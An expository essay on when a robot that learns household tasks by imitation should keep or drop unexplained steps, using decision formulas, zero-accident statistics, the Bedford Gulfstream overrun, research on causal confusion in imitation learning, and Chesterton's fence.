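Anyone can make the left side as large as they like by imagining a worse disaster. Suppose someone claims that failing to tap the rolling pin brings down a curse, which would do a billion times as much harm as the time lost to tapping. The robot should then keep the tap whenever *p* is above one in a billion, and hardly anyone can be that sure that a claim is false. The same reasoning would preserve any ritual. It would also support never tapping, because the tap might be what brings down the curse. With no evidence for either story, the two imagined losses cancel out, leaving only the second or two that the tap takes.

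So *p* and *L* both need evidence. For the gas check, that evidence could come from records of kitchen fires and knowledge of how gas burns. For a step that nobody can explain, the best starting point would be the share of similar steps that turned out to matter, but nobody has measured that share in a fair sample.

A careless estimate of *p* does little harm for one step, but a household robot may learn hundreds. Suppose its daily routine includes 200 unexplained steps with a cost of 1 each, and the designer sets *p* at 1 per cent for all of them as a precaution. With *L* at 1,000, dropping a step has an estimated expected loss of 10, so the robot keeps them all. If only one such step in 10,000 matters, the robot incurs a cost of 200 a day to avoid an expected loss of 20. The cost of each step may also rise as steps accumulate. The family won't notice one extra minute before dinner, but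 if the extra steps add up to an hour, they may switch the robot off and lose the useful checks as well.

### What a test is worth

The robot could also find out whether the step matters. If it will do the task *N* more times, keeping the step costs *cN* and dropping it costs *pLN* on average. Without a test, the best it can do is the smaller of the two. After a perfect test, it pays for the step only if the step matters, which costs *pcN* on average. The test is therefore worth its price *T* if

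*T* < min(*cN*, *pLN*) − *pcN*

The table uses a step that costs 1, a loss of 1,000 and 1,000 future uses.

| Probability that the step matters | Best choice without a test | Expected cost of that choice | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Drop it | 100 | 99.9 |
| 0.1% | Either | 1,000 | 999 |
| 10% | Keep it | 1,000 | 900 |
| 50% | Keep it | 1,000 | 500 |
| 90% | Keep it | 1,000 | 100 |

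A test is most useful when keeping and dropping the step look equally good, and much less useful when the robot is already nearly sure whether the step matters. If *L* is smaller than *c*, the robot should drop the step even if it matters, so the limit on *T* is negative.

The expected loss from testing has to include any harm the test does. With *p* at 10 per cent, each trial omission has an expected loss of 100 and saves 1, so nine trials have a net expected loss of 891, almost all of the 900 that the answer is worth. Such losses can make an omission test not worth running even when the answer would be valuable.

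The loss disappears if the trial takes place in simulation or someone can undo the damage. An engineer who trims a recording can keep the original, and a cook can throw away one batch of tough dough. But a simulation contains only the effects its programmers put in, so if they left out the way gluten relaxes, resting the dough will look useless in every run.

### How many harmless omissions are enough

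Few real tests are perfect, and an omission test is especially weak when harm is rare. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons about this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when many were reporting operations with no complications. If *n* is above 30 and a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

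The same reasoning applies to omissions. If each omission causes harm with probability *r*, the chance that *n* in a row are harmless is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5 per cent when *r* is more than about 3/*n*.

If the accident a step prevents is 10,000 times as bad as having to do the step, the robot should drop the step only if skipping it causes an accident less than once in 10,000 times. To show this from harmless omissions alone, the robot would have to skip the step about 30,000 times without an accident, which would take 82 years at one dinner a day. A thousand robots could do this in a month. But if the true rate were one accident in a thousand omissions, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident on the first evening, in a home whose owners may never have agreed to the experiment.

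Pilots have run this kind of test unintentionally. In May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The crew had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. They would have noticed if they had moved the controls before takeoff, as the manufacturer required. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that the same pilots had not done the complete check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

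That is about 170 harmless omissions, which is still consistent with a disaster as often as once in 57 takeoffs. They were nevertheless enough to make the check feel unimportant. In AVweb's *NTSB*, a news report on the case, the investigator William Bramble explained that crews who do routine checks for years without finding a problem "may begin to regard such checks as less important". He called the result procedural drift. A policy cloned from this crew's flights would also have learned to skip the check.

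Other crews also skipped the check, though usually less often. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by business aircraft over three years. Crews did only part of the check before 22,458 flights and none of it before 2,923. Even if all 2,923 flights had ended safely, that record would still be consistent with an accident rate of about one in 970.

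The Bedford crash changed pilots' behaviour only a little. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.80 to 1.47 per cent, but partial checks were about as common as before. The NTSB has counted four accidents within two years in which pilots tried to fly with the controls locked. Records like these distinguish the flight-control check from the rolling-pin curse because they show that skipping the check can lead to a real loss.

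A robot that uses the 3/*n* limit to make decisions will probably overestimate the true rate, because the limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using such limits to be conservative can backfire, and that it is better to start from everything already known.

Suppose a robot has time for only one of two checks that prevent equally bad accidents. It has skipped the first check 50 times without harm, so the upper limit on the accident rate when that check is skipped is 6 per cent. The rate for the second is 5 per cent, based on a long record. Using the upper limit, the robot would choose the first check, even if anyone who knew the appliance would estimate that skipping it causes an accident only once in 10,000 times.

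### Delayed harm and backup steps

More trials don't help if the harm comes after the test has ended. A family could eat badly soaked cassava for a week, feel well, and conclude that the extra nights of soaking were unnecessary. The trial has to last until the illness appears, and someone has to connect it with a meal eaten weeks or years before.

Steps that back each other up cause a different problem, because each can appear useless when tested alone. Suppose the cook fails to turn the burner knob fully off one evening in 100, and independently fails to close the cylinder valve equally often. Gas escapes only when both go wrong, on one evening in 10,000. A robot that leaves out only the valve step for 30 evenings has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no leak, and the same chance if it later leaves out only the knob step for 30 evenings. The chance that both steps appear useless is therefore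 55 per cent, and if the robot then drops both, gas escapes every evening.

The learner could avoid this mistake by testing the remaining steps again after each removal, or by leaving out steps in pairs. Testing every pair soon takes many trials, though. A task with 20 steps has 190 pairs, and 1,140 groups of three if the learner also checks for steps with two backups.

The Gulfstream had two backups in case the crew forgot to release the gust lock. The control check should have caught the mistake, and a mechanical interlock should have stopped the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees. When investigators tried nine other aircraft of the same type, the levers moved three to four times as far. Someone who dropped the check because the interlock seemed to make it redundant would have relied on a part that didn't work as designed.

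Creating the fault on purpose is often quicker than waiting for it. A pilot who tries the controls in a parked aircraft with the gust lock on will find at once that they don't move. This one attempt reveals the purpose of the check, which 170 takeoffs without the check had not revealed. In the kitchen, a technician could connect a cylinder of compressed air, leave the burner knob open and see whether closing the valve stops the flow. Neither test measures how often people forget the lock or the knob, so the designer still needs records to estimate *L*.

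### When the robot has learned the wrong cue

An omission test can also make a useless step look essential if the robot has learned the wrong cue for an action, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that fits the recordings very well. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

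The cook always taps the rolling pin just before she rolls the dough, so a robot could learn the tap as its cue to start rolling. If an engineer then blocks the tap, the robot may never start. The tap would then seem necessary for making the bread, even though only this policy depends on it. Cutting the tap from the recordings and retraining the robot would be a fairer test of whether the step is necessary.

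Causal confusion is hard to notice during training because the wrong cue often improves the predictions. In a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it. But it needed human intervention more than twice as often and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The remedy begins by training one network that can act on any subset of the possible cues. There are 2ⁿ subsets of *n* cues. To find the right one, the learner can try different subsets and see which scores best, or it can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the choice of subset most affects the action.

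On two simple control tasks, trial runs found the true cues within tens of episodes, and asking the expert questions also worked. DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. On three Atari games, trial runs helped but questions did not, perhaps because agreeing with the expert doesn't quite mean playing well. De Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simple settings. Trial runs also need a score, and if a kitchen task were scored only on the bread, the smell of gas would look irrelevant.

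Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, uses an example with three signals to show why watching may not be enough. In one version, the first signal switches on the second, which switches on the third. In the other, the first switches on both, the third after a longer delay. The two versions can produce the same patterns, so an observer can't tell them apart, but switching on the second signal separately can reveal the difference.

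Lansdell's agent also learned to identify the right version when something else changed a signal and the agent could see which one. A robot could learn from accidents in a similar way. If the phone rings and the cook forgets to rest the dough, the robot can see what happens without that step, and nobody has to arrange a test. This works as long as the call had nothing to do with the dough.

### Later work on causal confusion

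In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) hide misleading cues from the learner without asking questions. They vary the situation in which each demonstration starts and use the results to choose which cues to hide. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a cue that influences the expert. It may keep some irrelevant cues, but this is usually less harmful than hiding a relevant one.

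Camera images contain too many values for anyone to test every subset. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), each image becomes an array of 153,600 numbers, so the method searches for the causes while it trains the policy.

Other methods get extra information from the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses the person's recorded gaze to steer the policy towards the right parts of the image. The cook doesn't have to explain anything, but the method would miss a valve that she closes by feel.

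In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers put physical markers on the objects that matter and talk about them during the demonstration. In a simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block from the middle of the table, although the block had always been on the left or right during training. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

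The method works partly by blacking out everything in the training images that the teacher did not mention. Dai and colleagues assume that the teacher can identify what matters. If the cook talks about flour and dough but never mentions the gas cylinder, the method blacks out the cylinder in those images.

A policy cloned with the right cues can still fail because small errors accumulate. In the maze experiments by Tagor and colleagues, such a policy reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in the easiest maze but only 31 per cent in the longest task.

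Causal confusion also continues to occur in new designs. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a persistent risk of imitation learning. In their system, a large trained policy stays fixed, and a small network learns corrections from the moments when a human operator takes over. They proved that if the small network is shown what the large policy was about to do, its task becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, for which it has far too few examples.

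In a simulation of a robot placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time on its own, 40 per cent with a correcting network that received the policy's planned actions as input, and 95 per cent with a correcting network that did not.

The system also prunes the operator's slow pace. It keeps the operator's path but uses the large policy's speed, on the assumption that the remote controls cause the slowness. Without this change, success was 77.5 per cent. The assumption suits a pad but would be wrong for a movement that has to be slow, such as pouring hot oil.

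The system treats the robot's action as acceptable when the operator doesn't take over. An operator who is watching the bread may not notice that the robot skipped the gas check, and the system would then treat the omission as acceptable.

### Asking the demonstrator

Asking the cook takes a minute, far less than most omission tests. But if the robot asks whether she taps the pin to shake off flour, she may agree just because it sounds sensible. *EgoAsk* (2026), a system that lets household robots ask people about their belongings, has a language model write the questions and instructs it to ask about one thing at a time, refer clearly to the object and presuppose nothing the person hasn't confirmed. "What happens if you don't tap the pin?" would follow those instructions.

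The robot also has to interpret the cook's answer correctly. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model used demonstrations to work out what people meant by vague instructions such as "Stay close". It was right 76.4 per cent of the time, and it rarely offered more than one interpretation of an instruction (the average was 1.12). A robot with a similar error rate should confirm its interpretation with the cook before it drops a step.

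The cook often won't know the reason. This is weak evidence that the step is useless, because people also take useful steps without knowing why. Suppose a robot gives a step a 10 per cent chance of mattering. If 80 per cent of cooks can't explain a step that matters and 90 per cent can't explain one that doesn't, "I don't know" lowers the probability only to 9 per cent.

She may still know whether she has ever left the step out, who taught it to her and whether she would mind if the robot stopped doing it. She may also be able to show what she can't explain. Merker and colleagues treat a question as an intervention, because it changes what the person pays attention to in the next demonstration. A robot could ask the cook to make the bread again as if guests were arriving in 20 minutes. The steps she refuses to cut are the ones she thinks matter, although she could be wrong.

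### Chesterton's fence

Chesterton's fence is a common name for the argument that people shouldn't remove something until they understand why it is there. The name comes from a 1929 example by the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in which a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer won't allow this until the first can explain what the fence is for.

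The argument allows the fence to be removed. The mistake is to assume that something has no use because the observer can't see one. A robot's failure to see a use is poor evidence that none exists when the robot has seen only a few videos.

The main objection to requiring an explanation before dropping a step is that the step may have no purpose. If the cook taps the pin out of habit, a robot that must first find the purpose of the tap will never drop it. Even when a step did have a purpose, the people who knew it may have died. The requirement therefore protects useless steps most, because nobody can explain what they are for.

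Chesterton's partial answer was that fences don't grow by themselves. Someone took the trouble to build the fence, and probably had a reason. His argument is therefore stronger for deliberate steps that take effort, such as fitting an interlock to an aircraft, than for small movements that can become habits by accident.

A learner who knows why a step was first added may still not know whether to keep it, because the step can lose its first purpose or gain a second one. Tukanoan cooks say they let cassava sit because it makes better bread, but the wait also removes cyanide.

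The formula for *T* suggests a compromise in which the robot looks for a reason only while the answer is worth more than the search. For the tap, that might mean asking the cook once and baking one batch of bread without the tap. For a gas valve or a gust lock, the search could be worth weeks of work, and the robot should keep the step in the meantime.

### A lead-in, a safety check and a long soak

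In Cowling's experiment with the ball and basket, copying the operator's initial pause did far more harm than wasting a few seconds, because one type of policy nearly always froze. The operator wasn't waiting for anything, so *p* was close to zero. Dropping the pause was also easy to test, since developers can trim it from a copy of the recordings, retrain, and go back if the robot does worse.

It can be hard to tell which recordings caused a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a way to trace a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them. This could help developers find harmful pauses, but only if they count safety lapses as failures too.

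For the gas check, suppose that sniffing takes 10 seconds, the cylinder leaks one evening in 1,000, and one missed leak in 100 causes a fire. Over 100,000 evenings, skipping the check would save about 278 hours and cause one fire on average. A fire that destroys a kitchen or kills someone is much worse than losing 278 hours. These numbers are invented, but the check would still be worth doing if fires were several times rarer.

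Leaving the step out is a bad way to test it, because evenings that pass without harm would be almost no evidence that the step is unnecessary. A useful test is to expose the robot's sensor to a safe test gas and see whether it responds. If it doesn't, the robot is copying the step without checking for gas, and the family needs a working detector.

A long soak is an expensive step. Suppose another night of soaking costs a cassava cook 10 per batch, there is a 90 per cent chance that it matters, and if it does, each omission causes 1,000 of damage. She should clearly keep the step. A perfect yes-or-no test would be worth at most 100 over 100 batches, because it would probably just confirm that she needs the extra night.

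Measuring the cyanide in the flour can be worth more than that, because it can also show how many nights are enough or whether an easier step would work as well. The cook gets the result before anyone eats the flour, whereas an omission test would mean waiting to see whether someone developed konzo. But the result applies only to roots like those tested, so the cook would need to measure again in a drought.
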